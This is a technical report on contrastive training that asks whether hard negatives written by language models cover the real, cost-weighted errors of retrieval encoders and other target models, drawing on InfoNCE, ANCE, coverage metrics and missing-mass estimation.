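# Do Model-Generated Hard Negatives Match the Errors Models Actually Make?

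## Contrastive training and where its negatives come from

A hard negative is a wrong example that a model has trouble telling apart from a right one. Developers use hard negatives to train and test models for image and document search, and they use similar examples to train models that look for mistakes in text, code and mathematics. For years they found these examples in existing collections or made them with simple rules. Many developers now have a language model write them, usually by altering something correct.

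Suppose a photograph has the caption "a black dog and a white cat". A language model rewrites the caption as "a white dog and a black cat", and developers train an image-search model to score the rewritten caption below the original. Even if the search model learns to reject swapped colours every time, people who search with it may not get fewer wrong pictures. Swapped colours may have been its usual mistake, or it may mostly have miscounted animals, confused foxes with dogs, or done something else that nobody thought to put in a prompt. Do the alterations match the errors the search model makes in use, or only the errors the language model can come up with?

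The case is close to current practice. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) contains a prompt instructing Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to write five short captions that are wrong for a given image but plausible as web captions. Each caption must change at least one important detail, such as the objects, their number, colours, actions, relationships or the scene. The list is sensible, but it came from whoever wrote the prompt and contains no information about the retrieval model's errors.

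### How the encoders work

A contrastive encoder maps an item to a vector, which is a list of numbers, and training places the vectors of matching items close together and those of non-matching items apart. The best-known example for images and text is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) and trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. It scores a pairing by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Each training batch of N pairs contains N real pairings and N² − N wrong ones, and each training step raises the similarity of the real pairings and lowers that of the wrong ones. CLIP's batch of 32,768 pairs contains over a billion wrong pairings.

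Nearly all of these negatives are obviously wrong, though. If the other captions in the batch describe airports and birthday cakes, the encoder can match our photograph to its caption by detecting "dog" and "cat", without encoding which animal is black.

Document search works in much the same way, with a query in place of the image and a passage in place of the caption. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) used two copies of the language model BERT, one for questions and one for passages, each producing a vector of 768 numbers. They computed the vectors for 21 million Wikipedia passages in advance, so answering a question only required finding the ones nearest to the question's vector. This makes search fast, but because each passage's vector is fixed before the question arrives, it has to contain every distinction that might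 matter later.

### The loss, and one example by hand

Most of these encoders learn by reducing a quantity called InfoNCE, a name that comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It treats training as a multiple-choice test, with one right item among several wrong ones. For a single query the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{+}/t)}{\exp(s_{+}/t) + \sum_j \exp(s_j/t)}$$

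Here $L$ is the loss, which training minimizes. The query is the image or question that needs a match, and the positive is the right item for it. The similarity between the query and the positive is $s_{+}$, and $s_j$ is the similarity between the query and the $j$-th negative. The sum runs over all the negatives, exp is the exponential function, and log is the natural logarithm. The temperature $t$ is a positive number that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction is the positive's softmax share, which lies between 0 and 1 and works like the probability that the model picks the right answer. CLIP averages this loss over both directions, image to caption and caption to image.

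Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.80, a hard negative has 0.75, an easy negative has 0.30, and the temperature is 0.05. Wang and Liu (2020) showed in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that the loss pushes each negative's similarity down with a strength equal to its softmax share divided by the temperature, and pulls the positive's similarity up with a strength equal to the sum of those pushes.

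| Item | Similarity | exp(s/t) | Softmax share | Push or pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.80 | 8,886,111 | 0.73 | 5.38 up |
| Hard negative | 0.75 | 3,269,017 | 0.27 | 5.38 down |
| Easy negative | 0.30 | 403 | 0.00003 | 0.0007 down |

The hard negative provides nearly all of the training signal. Matching it would take about 8,100 easy negatives, which helps explain why CLIP needed very large batches. Without the hard negative, the loss drops from 0.31 to 0.00005, and the encoder learns almost nothing more from this query.

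At a temperature of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the easy negative would contribute more than a quarter of the push. Wang and Liu also tried a loss that pushes equally on every negative, and it did much worse than the ordinary one. Results became competitive again when they applied the equal push only to the hardest negatives, which suggests that concentrating on hard negatives helps.

It is also temporary, because once training has brought the hard negative's similarity down to 0.60, its share is about 0.02 and its push is a fifteenth of what it was. Strictly, then, a hard negative is a wrong item that the model being trained currently scores almost as high as the right one, or higher. A caption that looks tricky to a person can still be easy for the encoder. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang et al., 2020) applies this definition in its sampling method, which favours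 negatives whose vectors currently lie near the query's.

The formula has no term for why a negative is wrong. Training lowers the score of "a white dog and a black cat" by making whatever change to the encoder does so most easily. That change may not involve learning which animal has which colour.

The source of the negatives also matters for a more general reason. Van den Oord and colleagues proved that the optimal score under InfoNCE is proportional to the probability of an item as a match for the query, divided by its probability under the distribution that supplies the negatives. Changing that distribution therefore changes the ideal encoder. Their proof draws all the negatives from a single distribution that does not depend on the query. A caption altered to suit a particular image breaks that assumption, so the result is only a guide here, but it is still a reason not to treat negatives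 from different sources as interchangeable.

### Negatives from the batch and from the collection

The negatives that need the least extra computation are the other items in the batch, since the encoder has already computed their vectors. They are still the usual starting point, and *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) uses InfoNCE with batch negatives as the baseline for every training strategy it compares. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* that the loss already gives harder negatives more weight, but a batch contains hard negatives only by chance.

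In text search, a random batch rarely contains a hard negative. Suppose 100 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages could pass for the right answer to some question. A random batch of 128 passages would contain one of them about once in 1,600 batches. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument in general form. Picking the hardest negatives in a batch does not help much when none of them are hard, and in the paper's experiments, training on only the hardest ones gave a slightly lower score than training on random ones, 0.256 against 0.261.

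Developers therefore began mining negatives, which means searching the existing collection for high-scoring wrong answers. Karpukhin and colleagues searched with BM25, an older formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and kept top results that did not contain the answer. Going from 31 to 127 batch negatives raised the share of questions with an answer in the first five retrieved passages from 52.1% to 55.8%. Adding one BM25 negative per question then raised it to 65.8%, and in a smaller-batch test a second one brought no further gain. BM25 negatives worked as a supplement to a broad supply of easy negatives but were much less effective alone. With seven negatives per question and no sharing within the batch, they beat random passages on the top-five measure but did slightly worse on the top-twenty one.

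Negatives that are hard for BM25 can be quite different from the encoder's own mistakes. Xiong and colleagues therefore mined negatives with the encoder they were training. Their method, ANCE, uses a recent copy of the encoder to recompute the vectors of the whole collection, then draws negatives from the passages that copy ranks near the top for each query. Their main measure on MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions, was the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten. The score was 0.261 with random negatives, 0.299 with BM25 negatives, 0.311 with a mixture of the two, and 0.330 with ANCE. The ANCE encoder was first trained on BM25 negatives, so its score reflects both BM25 and self-mined negatives. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, a survey by Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), treats the move from fixed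 to self-mined negatives as one of the field's main advances.

ANCE's negatives match the encoder's errors about as directly as training data can. When the encoder ranks an irrelevant passage above the right one, it makes an actual error on a real query and a real document, so no one has to guess what its errors look like. The match is imperfect because the encoder has changed slightly by the time it trains on these negatives, and the training queries may differ from those of later users.

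### Negatives written to order

*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems with mining negatives from a document collection. Mining can only find what the collection holds, so if no document gets the date wrong while getting everything else right, the encoder never trains on that case. Mining also selects passages by score, and a passage might score high because it tests a subtle distinction or just because it repeats the query's words. Finally, as the encoder improves, more of its top-ranked "wrong" passages are actually right answers that nobody labelled, known as false negatives.

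A generated negative, one that a model writes, seems to avoid the first two limits. The developer names a kind of mistake and gets examples of it. The appeal is clearest for captions, because hardly any collection contains both "a black dog and a white cat" and "a white dog and a black cat" with suitable photographs. *HNC* (2026) defines a hard negative caption as minimally contradictory, meaning that correcting one piece of information would make it true. Its pipeline fills templates from scene graphs, which are structured lists of the objects in an image and their relations, and takes the false detail from the same scene. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) replaces exactly one object, attribute or relation, using a language model for some of the alternatives.

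Simple rules can do some of this too. In NegCLIP, as *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) describes it, a program shuffles or swaps words in each caption and adds the results to the denominator of the image-to-text loss. The loss then compares each image with every altered caption in the batch as well as every ordinary one. In the worked example, the image's own altered caption would be the item at 0.75. But the rules don't take meaning into account, and *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that a swap can by chance leave the sentence true.

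In text retrieval, language models sometimes write hard negatives only when mining doesn't supply enough. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) sets a quota of 30 hard negatives per query, filters suspected false negatives out of the mined ones, and has a language model write replacements if too few remain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, relied on generation much more heavily. They used GPT-4 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 to produce 500,000 examples in 93 languages. For retrieval tasks, the model wrote the query, the right document and the hard negative together. In one example, the query is about data analysis in Microsoft Power BI and the hard negative is a tutorial on Excel. They then trained an encoder built on a different model, Mistral-7B.

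The pipeline, as described, discards malformed and duplicate outputs but doesn't check whether the Mistral encoder would have confused the Excel tutorial with the positive document. The tutorial counts as a hard negative because the prompt asked for one.

The encoder still did well. Trained on synthetic data alone, it averaged 63.1 on MTEB, a benchmark of 56 English datasets, compared with 66.6 when the training also included public labelled data. The gap was wider on the retrieval datasets, where it scored 46.9 compared with 56.9. It is hard to judge the negatives from these scores because the queries and correct answers were also synthetic.

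*Arctic-Embed* (2024), which presents a family of text encoders, used generated queries but mined negatives, because language models did not easily write negatives as good as those in a real collection. The paper reports this from experience rather than from a measured comparison, and models have improved since. The choice of generator also matters. *Negative Matters* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V2 tended to produce repetitive negatives, while GPT-4o did not. Two generators that produce different negatives for the same task would match the encoder's errors equally well only by chance.

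### Planted errors and real errors

The same idea is used outside search to train models that find or correct mistakes. A planted error is a mistake that a person, a rule or a model deliberately puts into a correct item. A real error is one that a model makes when attempting a correct answer. Planted errors are convenient because their location and the correct version are already known, while someone has to find and label real errors.

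*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tests whether small language models can learn to catch their own errors by training on inserted ones. The training data consisted of worked solutions to multiplication problems and sudoku puzzles. Four fifths were correct throughout, and the rest had one to four errors inserted at random places, each followed by a marker that it had been noticed and then a correction. The models did not learn to catch their own errors. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which studies video captions, uses language models to introduce one type of fault at a time into good critiques written by people, in order to measure how much each type matters. Planted errors are arguably the right tool for that purpose, because the measurement depends on holding everything else fixed.

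*Critique to Verify* (2025) uses a model's real errors as its wrong examples. Its pipeline trains a model to solve mathematics problems and records the solutions that model produces during training. A small language model, given the correct solution, writes critiques of these attempts, and the verifier, a model that judges solutions, learns from the critiques. This use of real errors is roughly like ANCE's in document search, except that here the solver makes the errors and the verifier has to detect them.

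To compare these set-ups, this report calls the model that writes the negatives the generator, and the model whose errors the negatives are meant to remove or detect the target model. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the main generator, and their target was the Mistral encoder. ANCE has a target but no generator. In the mathematics case, the target is the solver, although the verifier is the model that learns from the critiques.

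The people harmed when the target model fails are usually neither its developers nor anyone the generator has information about. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) uses GPT-5 to write negatives for a biomedical search model. These passages keep the surface of a relevant text but change its meaning. If the search model later returns a passage about the wrong dose or the wrong patient group, a clinician may act on it and a patient may suffer. Clinicians and patients need the negatives to cover the errors this particular search model makes, especially the harmful ones. InfoNCE does not prioritize harmful errors, because it pushes two negatives away from the query equally whenever they are equally similar to it, even if one is harmless and the other dangerous.

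## What it means for negatives to cover a model's errors

"Covering" a model's errors can mean at least four things, and a set of negatives can do well on one and badly on another:

- Presence: each of the target model's real errors appears at least once among the negatives.
- Proportion: the errors are about as common among the negatives, relative to each other, as they are in the target's output.
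- Cost-weighted coverage: like presence, except that a harmful error counts for more than a harmless one.
- Removal: after training on the negatives, the target model stops making the error.

Before training, a developer can check whether the negatives include the model's errors, whether they include them in the right proportions, and how well they cover the errors when each is weighted by its seriousness. Users care about whether training on the negatives removes the errors, which the developer can only find out by training the model.

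To put numbers on these, sort errors into types. Let $p(e)$ be the share of the target's errors that are of type $e$, $q(e)$ the share of the generator's negatives of that type, $c(e)$ the cost of one such error, and $n$ the number of negatives. One negative misses type $e$ with probability $1-q(e)$. If the generator writes its negatives independently, all $n$ miss it with probability $(1-q(e))^n$. The expected presence is therefore

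$$\sum_e p(e)\,\bigl[1-(1-q(e))^n\bigr]$$

For cost-weighted coverage, replace $p(e)$ with $p(e)c(e)$ and divide the result by the sum of $p(e)c(e)$ over all types.

### A worked example

Suppose a medical search model sometimes returns the wrong passage, and a generator has written 1,000 negatives for it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Type of error | Share of negatives, q | Share of real errors, p | Cost, c | Chance of appearing at least once | Share of total cost |
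|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong disease | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 | about 100% | 5% |
| Wrong drug | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | about 100% | 5% |
| Wrong patient group | 0.099 | 0.30 | 2 | about 100% | 15% |
| Wrong dose | 0.001 | 0.30 | 10 | 63% | 75% |

Presence averages about 89% and cost-weighted coverage about 72% over the sets the generator might have produced. In 63% of cases the set contains a wrong dose, and both figures are 100%. In the other 37% it contains none, so presence is 70% and cost-weighted coverage is 25%.

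Either way, the type that causes 75% of the cost gets about 0.1% of the training examples, or one passage in the whole set of 1,000. Writing more negatives doesn't change that share, but it does make the set more likely to include a wrong dose. The chance is 63% with 1,000 negatives and 95% with 3,000, and with 10,000 it is practically certain that the set includes one. If the 1,000 negatives consist of 500 independent ones and their near-copies, the chance falls from 63% to 39%.

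Measures of image generators have the same weakness. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) explain in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* that a common measure counts a real image as covered if a single generated image lies close enough, so it can miss large differences in frequency. Their replacement gives a real image full credit only when several generated images lie nearby. If we required five negatives of each type in the medical example, presence would drop from 89% to 70%, because a set of 1,000 almost never contains five wrong doses.

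Comparing proportions requires a different measure. A simple one is the sum, over all types, of the smaller of $p(e)$ and $q(e)$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two have no types in common. Here it is 0.50. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) uses related measures, Jaccard similarity and Jensen-Shannon divergence, to compare the columns where model-written and real errors occur in data tables.

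A single figure for the whole distribution can hide a type of error that the generator badly underproduces. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how well language models reproduce the distribution they learned from. It measures how often an item drawn from the true distribution is at least $N$ times as likely there as under the model. In our example, with $N$ at 100, this is true of 30% of items, all of them wrong doses, which the generator underproduces by a factor of 300. In the paper's experiment on a graph-reasoning task, this measure got worse during training even while the average mismatch kept shrinking.

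Presence also doesn't account for negatives that match no error. In mutation testing, programmers plant bugs in working code to find out whether their tests catch them. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared planted bugs with 851 real ones, and counted a real bug as matched if the tests that reveal it also caught at least one planted bug. DeepSeek-V3, given a prompt with six real bugs as examples, matched 91.1% of the real bugs, but only 50.8% of its planted bugs met the loose standard of failing some of the same tests as the corresponding real bug. With a different prompt, slightly more of the model's planted bugs met that standard (52.0%), but they matched only 69.3% of the real bugs. PIT, a rule-based tool, planted more than ten times as many bugs as DeepSeek-V3 did with either prompt, yet matched only 40.1% of the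 real ones. The formula predicts such gaps for error types with a $q(e)$ of zero, since no number of negatives will include them.

Removal has to be measured by comparing error rates on the same kind of queries, because shares always add up to 1 however many errors remain. Suppose the medical model made 100 errors per 1,000 queries, and training removed every one except the wrong doses. Its errors would fall by 70%, but their total harm would fall by only 25%. High presence does not guarantee removal either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserting errors did not elicit self-correction, even though the inserted errors included over 95% of the models' own multiplication errors.

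### Estimating coverage from a sample

Nobody knows $p(e)$ exactly, so a developer has to collect real errors and count how many have a match among the negatives. If 95 out of 100 do, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. With 950 out of 1,000, it narrows to about 93% to 96%. These are Wilson intervals, which are more reliable near 100% than the usual plus-or-minus formula.

Checking negatives against a sample of a model's errors works only if the sample wasn't used to make the negatives. Developers reasonably look at some errors, list the types they see, and put the list in the generator's prompt. If the generator follows the prompt, the negatives will cover every type in the sample, so checking them against that sample is uninformative. Their coverage of future errors then depends on how many of those errors are of types missing from the sample.

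The Good-Turing method estimates the share of future errors that will belong to types not yet seen. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. If we remove one error from the sample at random, its type is missing from the rest exactly when that type occurred once. The fraction of such errors is therefore the chance that the removed error would have been of a new type, which is why it can serve as an estimate for future errors. If 200 errors include 24 types seen once, about 12% of future errors will belong to unseen types, and a prompt listing every known type would not cover them.

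The 12% is a rough estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of such an estimate at about 0.61 divided by the sample size, so an estimate from 200 errors is typically off by up to 5.5 percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a looser guarantee that holds for every possible distribution. With 200 errors, it places the unseen share within 36 points of the estimate at 95% confidence, and getting within 5 points takes over 10,000 errors.

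Developers also tend to keep collecting data until the estimate looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The method works like a gambler betting that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold. The gambler gains a little whenever a test turns up nothing new and loses whenever a test reveals a new kind of failure, so large winnings are strong evidence that the chance is below the threshold.

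In a test that drew sessions at random with replacement from 4,961 real coding-agent sessions, the method needed 3,045 draws on average to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind of failure. That guarantee is weak because only about 15% of sessions contained any failure. A 10% chance of a new kind would mean that two thirds of failures were still of types not seen before.

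None of these estimates measures how much harm an unseen error does. In the medical example, the average error does 4 units of harm. If no error can do more than 10, an unseen share of 12% accounts for at most 1.2 of those 4 units. Without such a maximum, the sample puts no limit on the unseen errors' contribution. Li and colleagues likewise note that, in general, sampling can't bound expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

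Even for known error types, someone has to choose how much weight each one gets. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) give a risk-weighted formula close to cost-weighted coverage. They apply it to movement data from wearable sensors, weighting a fall five times as heavily as walking. They call those weights illustrative, and a hospital would need to justify its own.

### Who decides what counts as the same error?

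Every figure so far depends on how someone sorted the errors into types. The Good-Turing estimate of what is missing is 0% if all 200 errors count as one type, "wrong passage", and 100% if each error is described in enough detail that no two share a type.

Less extreme choices of error types also affect coverage. In the medical example, merging "wrong patient group" and "wrong dose" into "wrong clinical detail" creates a type that makes up 10% of the negatives. That type is certain to appear, so presence and cost-weighted coverage both rise to 100%, even though the negatives are the same. A generator that never wrote a wrong dose would get the same score.

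Li and colleagues found 538 types of failure in their coding sessions when they clustered written descriptions of the failures, and 451 when they asked a language model to group failures that the same fix would address. Pal and colleagues divided the same 1,533 windows of sensor data into 14, 44 and then 78 states, and the share of the data in poorly represented states rose each time. They show mathematically why merging categories can only understate what is missing. Splitting categories too finely can overstate it. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that treating paraphrases as separate types inflates the count of types seen once, and therefore the estimate of what remains unseen.

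Measured coverage also depends on how closely a negative must match an error. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses language models to write programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to puzzles whose solutions are grids. The programs reproduced 44.4% of 6,261 distinct errors when two cells were allowed to differ, and 37.4% when every cell had to match. Counting each error once for every person who made it raised the exact-match figure to 42.7%, so the programs reproduced common errors more often than rare ones.

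*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes individual failures, the categories a researcher puts them in, the underlying causes that nobody observes directly, and the fixes. For training, the fixes seem the best guide to sorting errors. Under this approach, two errors belong to the same type if training against one also stops the other, which is close to Li and colleagues' suggestion that a failure is new if existing fixes would not prevent it. But a developer can only find this out by training the model, and coverage was supposed to be checkable beforehand. In practice, a presence figure means little unless it comes with the categories and the matching rule, and it is much more convincing if it does not fall much under finer categories.

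### Errors that nobody noticed

The mix of errors in a sample also depends on where the sample came from. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) sorted the errors that language models made when writing code. On an artificial benchmark, 71.8% were assertion errors, where the code ran but a test found the wrong result. Type errors, where code uses one kind of data as if it were another, made up a share about 20 percentage points larger on real software projects than on the benchmark. Negatives matched to the benchmark's errors would therefore include too small a share of type errors to match those from real projects.

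Samples collected from complaints are biased in a more worrying way, because people report only the errors they notice. A clinician who asks about asthma notices at once if the passage is about eczema, but a passage about the right drug at the wrong dose looks fine. Suppose people notice only one in ten of the wrong doses and all of the other errors. Wrong doses then make up 4% of the collected errors instead of 30%. The same 1,000 negatives, measured against that sample, have a presence of 98% instead of 89% and a cost-weighted coverage of 92% instead of 72%. Collecting more complaints makes the developer more confident in these numbers without correcting them.

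If the developer knows the chance of noticing each type, they can apply a standard correction and count each wrong dose ten times. The correction fails when the chance is zero, because there are no noticed cases to multiply. Li and colleagues therefore require that every true failure have some minimum chance of a proper check, even when an automatic judge has passed it. In one test, their judge agreed with the reference labels 82% of the time, and they checked a random tenth of sessions regardless of its verdict. This cut the number of careful labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but required running 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. For a search model, the equivalent is to have an expert read a random sample of all results, including the ones nobody complained about.

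### The argument in four premises

The case for training on generated negatives usually goes unstated. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The generator can write plausible errors.
2. These include the errors the target model makes.
3. Training on them stops the target from making those errors.
4. The errors it stops making are the costly ones.

Premise 1 fails if the generated errors are ones no model or person would make, so that they are easy to tell from real ones. Bannihatti Kumar (2022), in *Evaluation of large-scale synthetic data for Grammar Error Correction*, trained a classifier to recognize grammar mistakes that people would plausibly make. It accepted 26% of the examples from one model-based method, 18% from another, and 10% from a rule-based one. The exact figures are somewhat suspect because the classifier learned its idea of "implausible" from rule-made examples and may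 partly have been detecting the use of rules. Still, a corrector trained on the accepted examples scored 40.6 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 36.6 for one trained on the rejected examples. Those generators are old, and premise 1 is probably the easiest of the four for current models to meet.

A fresh random sample of the target's errors would refute premise 2 if a large part of them, weighted by cost, had no match among the negatives. The mutation-testing results are moderately encouraging, though the real bugs were programmers' mistakes rather than another model's. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) raised the share of real bugs matched from 57.9% to 92.6%, mostly using fairly small open models. They showed the generator similar real bugs from a collection of 130,000, fine-tuned it on planted bugs known to resemble real ones, and had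 it work on smaller pieces of code. The gain suggests that a generator without this help misses many bugs it is capable of writing. But somebody had to collect the real bugs first, which weakens one of the main attractions of generated negatives.

Testing premise 3 requires training two copies of the target model, one with the generated negatives and the other with the same number of mined negatives. If the first copy makes at least as many real errors on new queries as the second, the generated negatives have shown no advantage over the mined ones. The comparison should count every kind of error, because a model that learns to reject the generated negatives can also start rejecting correct items.

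Premise 3 can also fail in a way that helps the case for generation. A model trained on negatives with swapped colours might learn to keep track of which animal is which, and so stop mixing up their sizes as well, even though no negative mentioned size. Premise 2 is therefore not strictly necessary. A developer needs to show that the negatives resemble real errors only when there is no direct evidence that training reduced those errors.

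Premise 4 is false whenever the number of errors falls much faster than the total harm they cause, as in the medical model, where errors fell by 70% and harm by 25%. It is the hardest premise to check because serious errors may be rare. If an error occurs once in 10,000 queries on average, a random test of 10,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

Generation does help with premise 4 in one way, by letting the developer choose $q(e)$. Once an expert has found that the medical model confuses doses, the developer can raise wrong-dose passages to as much as 75% of the set, to match their share of the harm.

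## Why a negative is hard for one model and easy for another

Adding wrong-dose passages to a training set helps only if the search model scores them close to or above the correct passage. A generated passage can contain the right kind of mistake and still score far below the correct passage, perhaps because its phrasing is unlike anything in the collection. Under InfoNCE, it then contributes almost no gradient. A passage's difficulty depends on the search model's current scores, which a generator usually can't access.

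### Sampling by the encoder's own scores

Robinson and colleagues worked out what happens when the encoder's scores decide which negatives it trains on. For a query $x$, their method favours a negative $x^-$ with probability

$$q_\beta(x^-) \propto e^{\beta\, s(x,\,x^-)}\; p(x^-)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity under the encoder being trained, $p(x^-)$ is the item's base frequency in the data, and $\beta \ge 0$ controls how strongly the method favours hard items. At $\beta = 0$, only the base frequencies matter. The method also tries to exclude negatives that are right answers, using a correction that the next section explains.

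Suppose three equally common negatives have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 under encoder A, and $\beta$ is 5. Encoder B ranks the three negatives in reverse order.

| Negative | Similarity under A | Weight for A | Similarity under B | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.87 |

Whether the first item is hard therefore depends on the encoder. If a developer used A's weights to choose negatives for B, those negatives would have an average similarity of 0.16 under B. Randomly chosen negatives would average 0.50, so B would be better off with those.

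An item's base frequency can outweigh its hardness. If the first item were ten times rarer, A would draw the second one more often. The method never draws an item with a base frequency of zero, whatever $\beta$ is, so, like mining, it cannot find items that the collection lacks.

Drawing from this distribution directly would mean scoring every item in the data for each query. Robinson and colleagues avoid that with importance weighting. They take an ordinary random batch and weight each negative's term in the loss by $e^{\beta s}$ divided by its batch average. In a batch of the three items above, the weights under encoder A would be 2.6 for the first, 0.35 for the second and 0.05 for the third. The weighting takes two extra lines of code. On tinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, it raised classification accuracy from 53.4% to 57.0%. On another image dataset, training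 with the weights needed 60 passes through the data to match what the ordinary loss achieved in 400.

However, the weights can only favour items already in the batch, which is a serious limit in text search. Xiong and colleagues compared batch negatives with the 100 wrong passages that their encoder scored highest for each query. They found no overlap, even when they picked the hardest negatives in each batch.

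### What the theory proves about large β

Robinson and colleagues prove that, as $\beta$ grows, the loss of a fixed encoder approaches the highest loss that any choice of true negatives could give it. The idea is fairly simple. Let $M$ be the highest similarity that any true negative has to the query, and pick a small gap $\varepsilon$. The chance of drawing a negative with a similarity below $M - \varepsilon$ is at most

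$$\frac{e^{-\beta\varepsilon/2}}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the base share of true negatives within $\varepsilon/2$ of the maximum. Raising $\beta$ shrinks the numerator and leaves $\rho$ alone, so eventually almost every draw is close to the hardest one available.

The rarer the hardest negatives are, the larger $\beta$ has to be. If they make up one in a million and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the bound doesn't fall below 1% until $\beta$ reaches about 370. The bound may well be loose, but it suggests that rare hard negatives are difficult to reach by reweighting.

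The result assumes that the loss averages over infinitely many negatives, that all of them are true negatives, and that every possible input has some chance of appearing in the data. It also treats the encoder as fixed, so it doesn't show that training with a large $\beta$ will produce a good encoder.

A second theorem describes the best possible encoder against worst-case negatives, assuming that every item belongs to one of a finite number of classes. That encoder gives all items in a class the same vector and spreads the classes as far apart as possible. This is ideal for sorting photographs of trees by species, but whether it suits captions depends on how narrowly the classes are defined. If all captions about a dog and a cat formed a single class, the optimal encoder would discard the information about which animal is black.

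In the paper's image experiments, a larger $\beta$ did not reliably help. When the researchers used class labels to supply true positive pairs, which makes the correction for false negatives more accurate, accuracy rose with $\beta$ and then levelled off. They therefore attribute the inconsistent results to false negatives, since the highest-scoring negatives are also the most likely to be positives.

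### Hardness borrowed from another model

The proof requires the target's own similarity in the exponent. If the similarity comes from another model, a large $\beta$ selects the negatives that are worst for that other model, as in the table. The theory applies even less to a language model prompted for hard negatives, because its output doesn't depend on any model's similarity scores. Its negatives may be hard for the target, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

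Negatives that are hard for one model can still help train another. BM25 selects negatives without using the encoder, and Xiong and colleagues found that only 15% of them overlapped with the encoder's top-scoring wrong passages, yet BM25 negatives improved their results considerably. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Hard Negative Sampling via LLM-based Clustering*, group items using a language model's representations and draw negatives from the same group. They report that this outperformed standard methods on public datasets and in a large online recommendation system. *Hard Negative Sampling via Large Language Models for Recommendation* (2025) goes further by fine-tuning the generator on collaborative-filtering signals, which are patterns in what different users choose. These signals give the generator some information about the task beyond what words mean, and this method also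 outperformed those it was compared with.

Borrowing presumably works better the more similar the two models are. In a pilot experiment reported in *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2021) observed that well-trained dense retrievers tend to retrieve the same documents but rank them differently. A complete reversal like the one between A and B is therefore unlikely for two such retrievers. Dense retrievers and BM25 differ much more. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, they shared fewer than 25% of their top 100 results.

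A developer who wants generated negatives can recover part of the guarantee by having the generator write many candidates and keeping the ones the target scores highest. The generator's distribution then replaces $p$ in the formula, so a large $\beta$ leads to the hardest negatives the generator can write. These may still be easier than the hardest negatives in the collection, and selection won't produce a wrong dose if the generator never writes one.

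### Why fixed negatives go stale

The target's scores also change during training, so a negative that was hard at the start may not stay hard. This affects most generated negatives, because developers usually generate them before training begins. Wischounig and colleagues point out that a generator could in principle write new ones during training, based on the target's current state.

Zhan and colleagues analysed the problem for mined negatives. Training lowers the scores of the fixed set of negatives, but other passages can become harder without raising the loss, because the loss only compares the right passage with that set. In the worst case, the training loss would be zero because the right passage outranks all of its fixed negatives, yet the passage would still sit near the bottom of a collection of 8.8 million, below millions of passages that the encoder never trained on.

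To see how much this matters in practice, they started from an encoder trained on BM25 negatives, mined new negatives every 5,000 steps, and tracked the overlap between those negatives and the documents the encoder currently ranked highest. The overlap always stayed below 70%, partly because dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, alters the scores at every step. Accuracy rose and fell with each refresh and was usually worse than with random negatives. When they mined at every step, accuracy improved steadily. They concede that careful tuning can reduce the instability, as ANCE's good results suggest. Xiong and colleagues had reported a higher overlap for ANCE, starting at 63% and converging to 100%, but they compared its negatives with the results at test time, when dropout is normally off.

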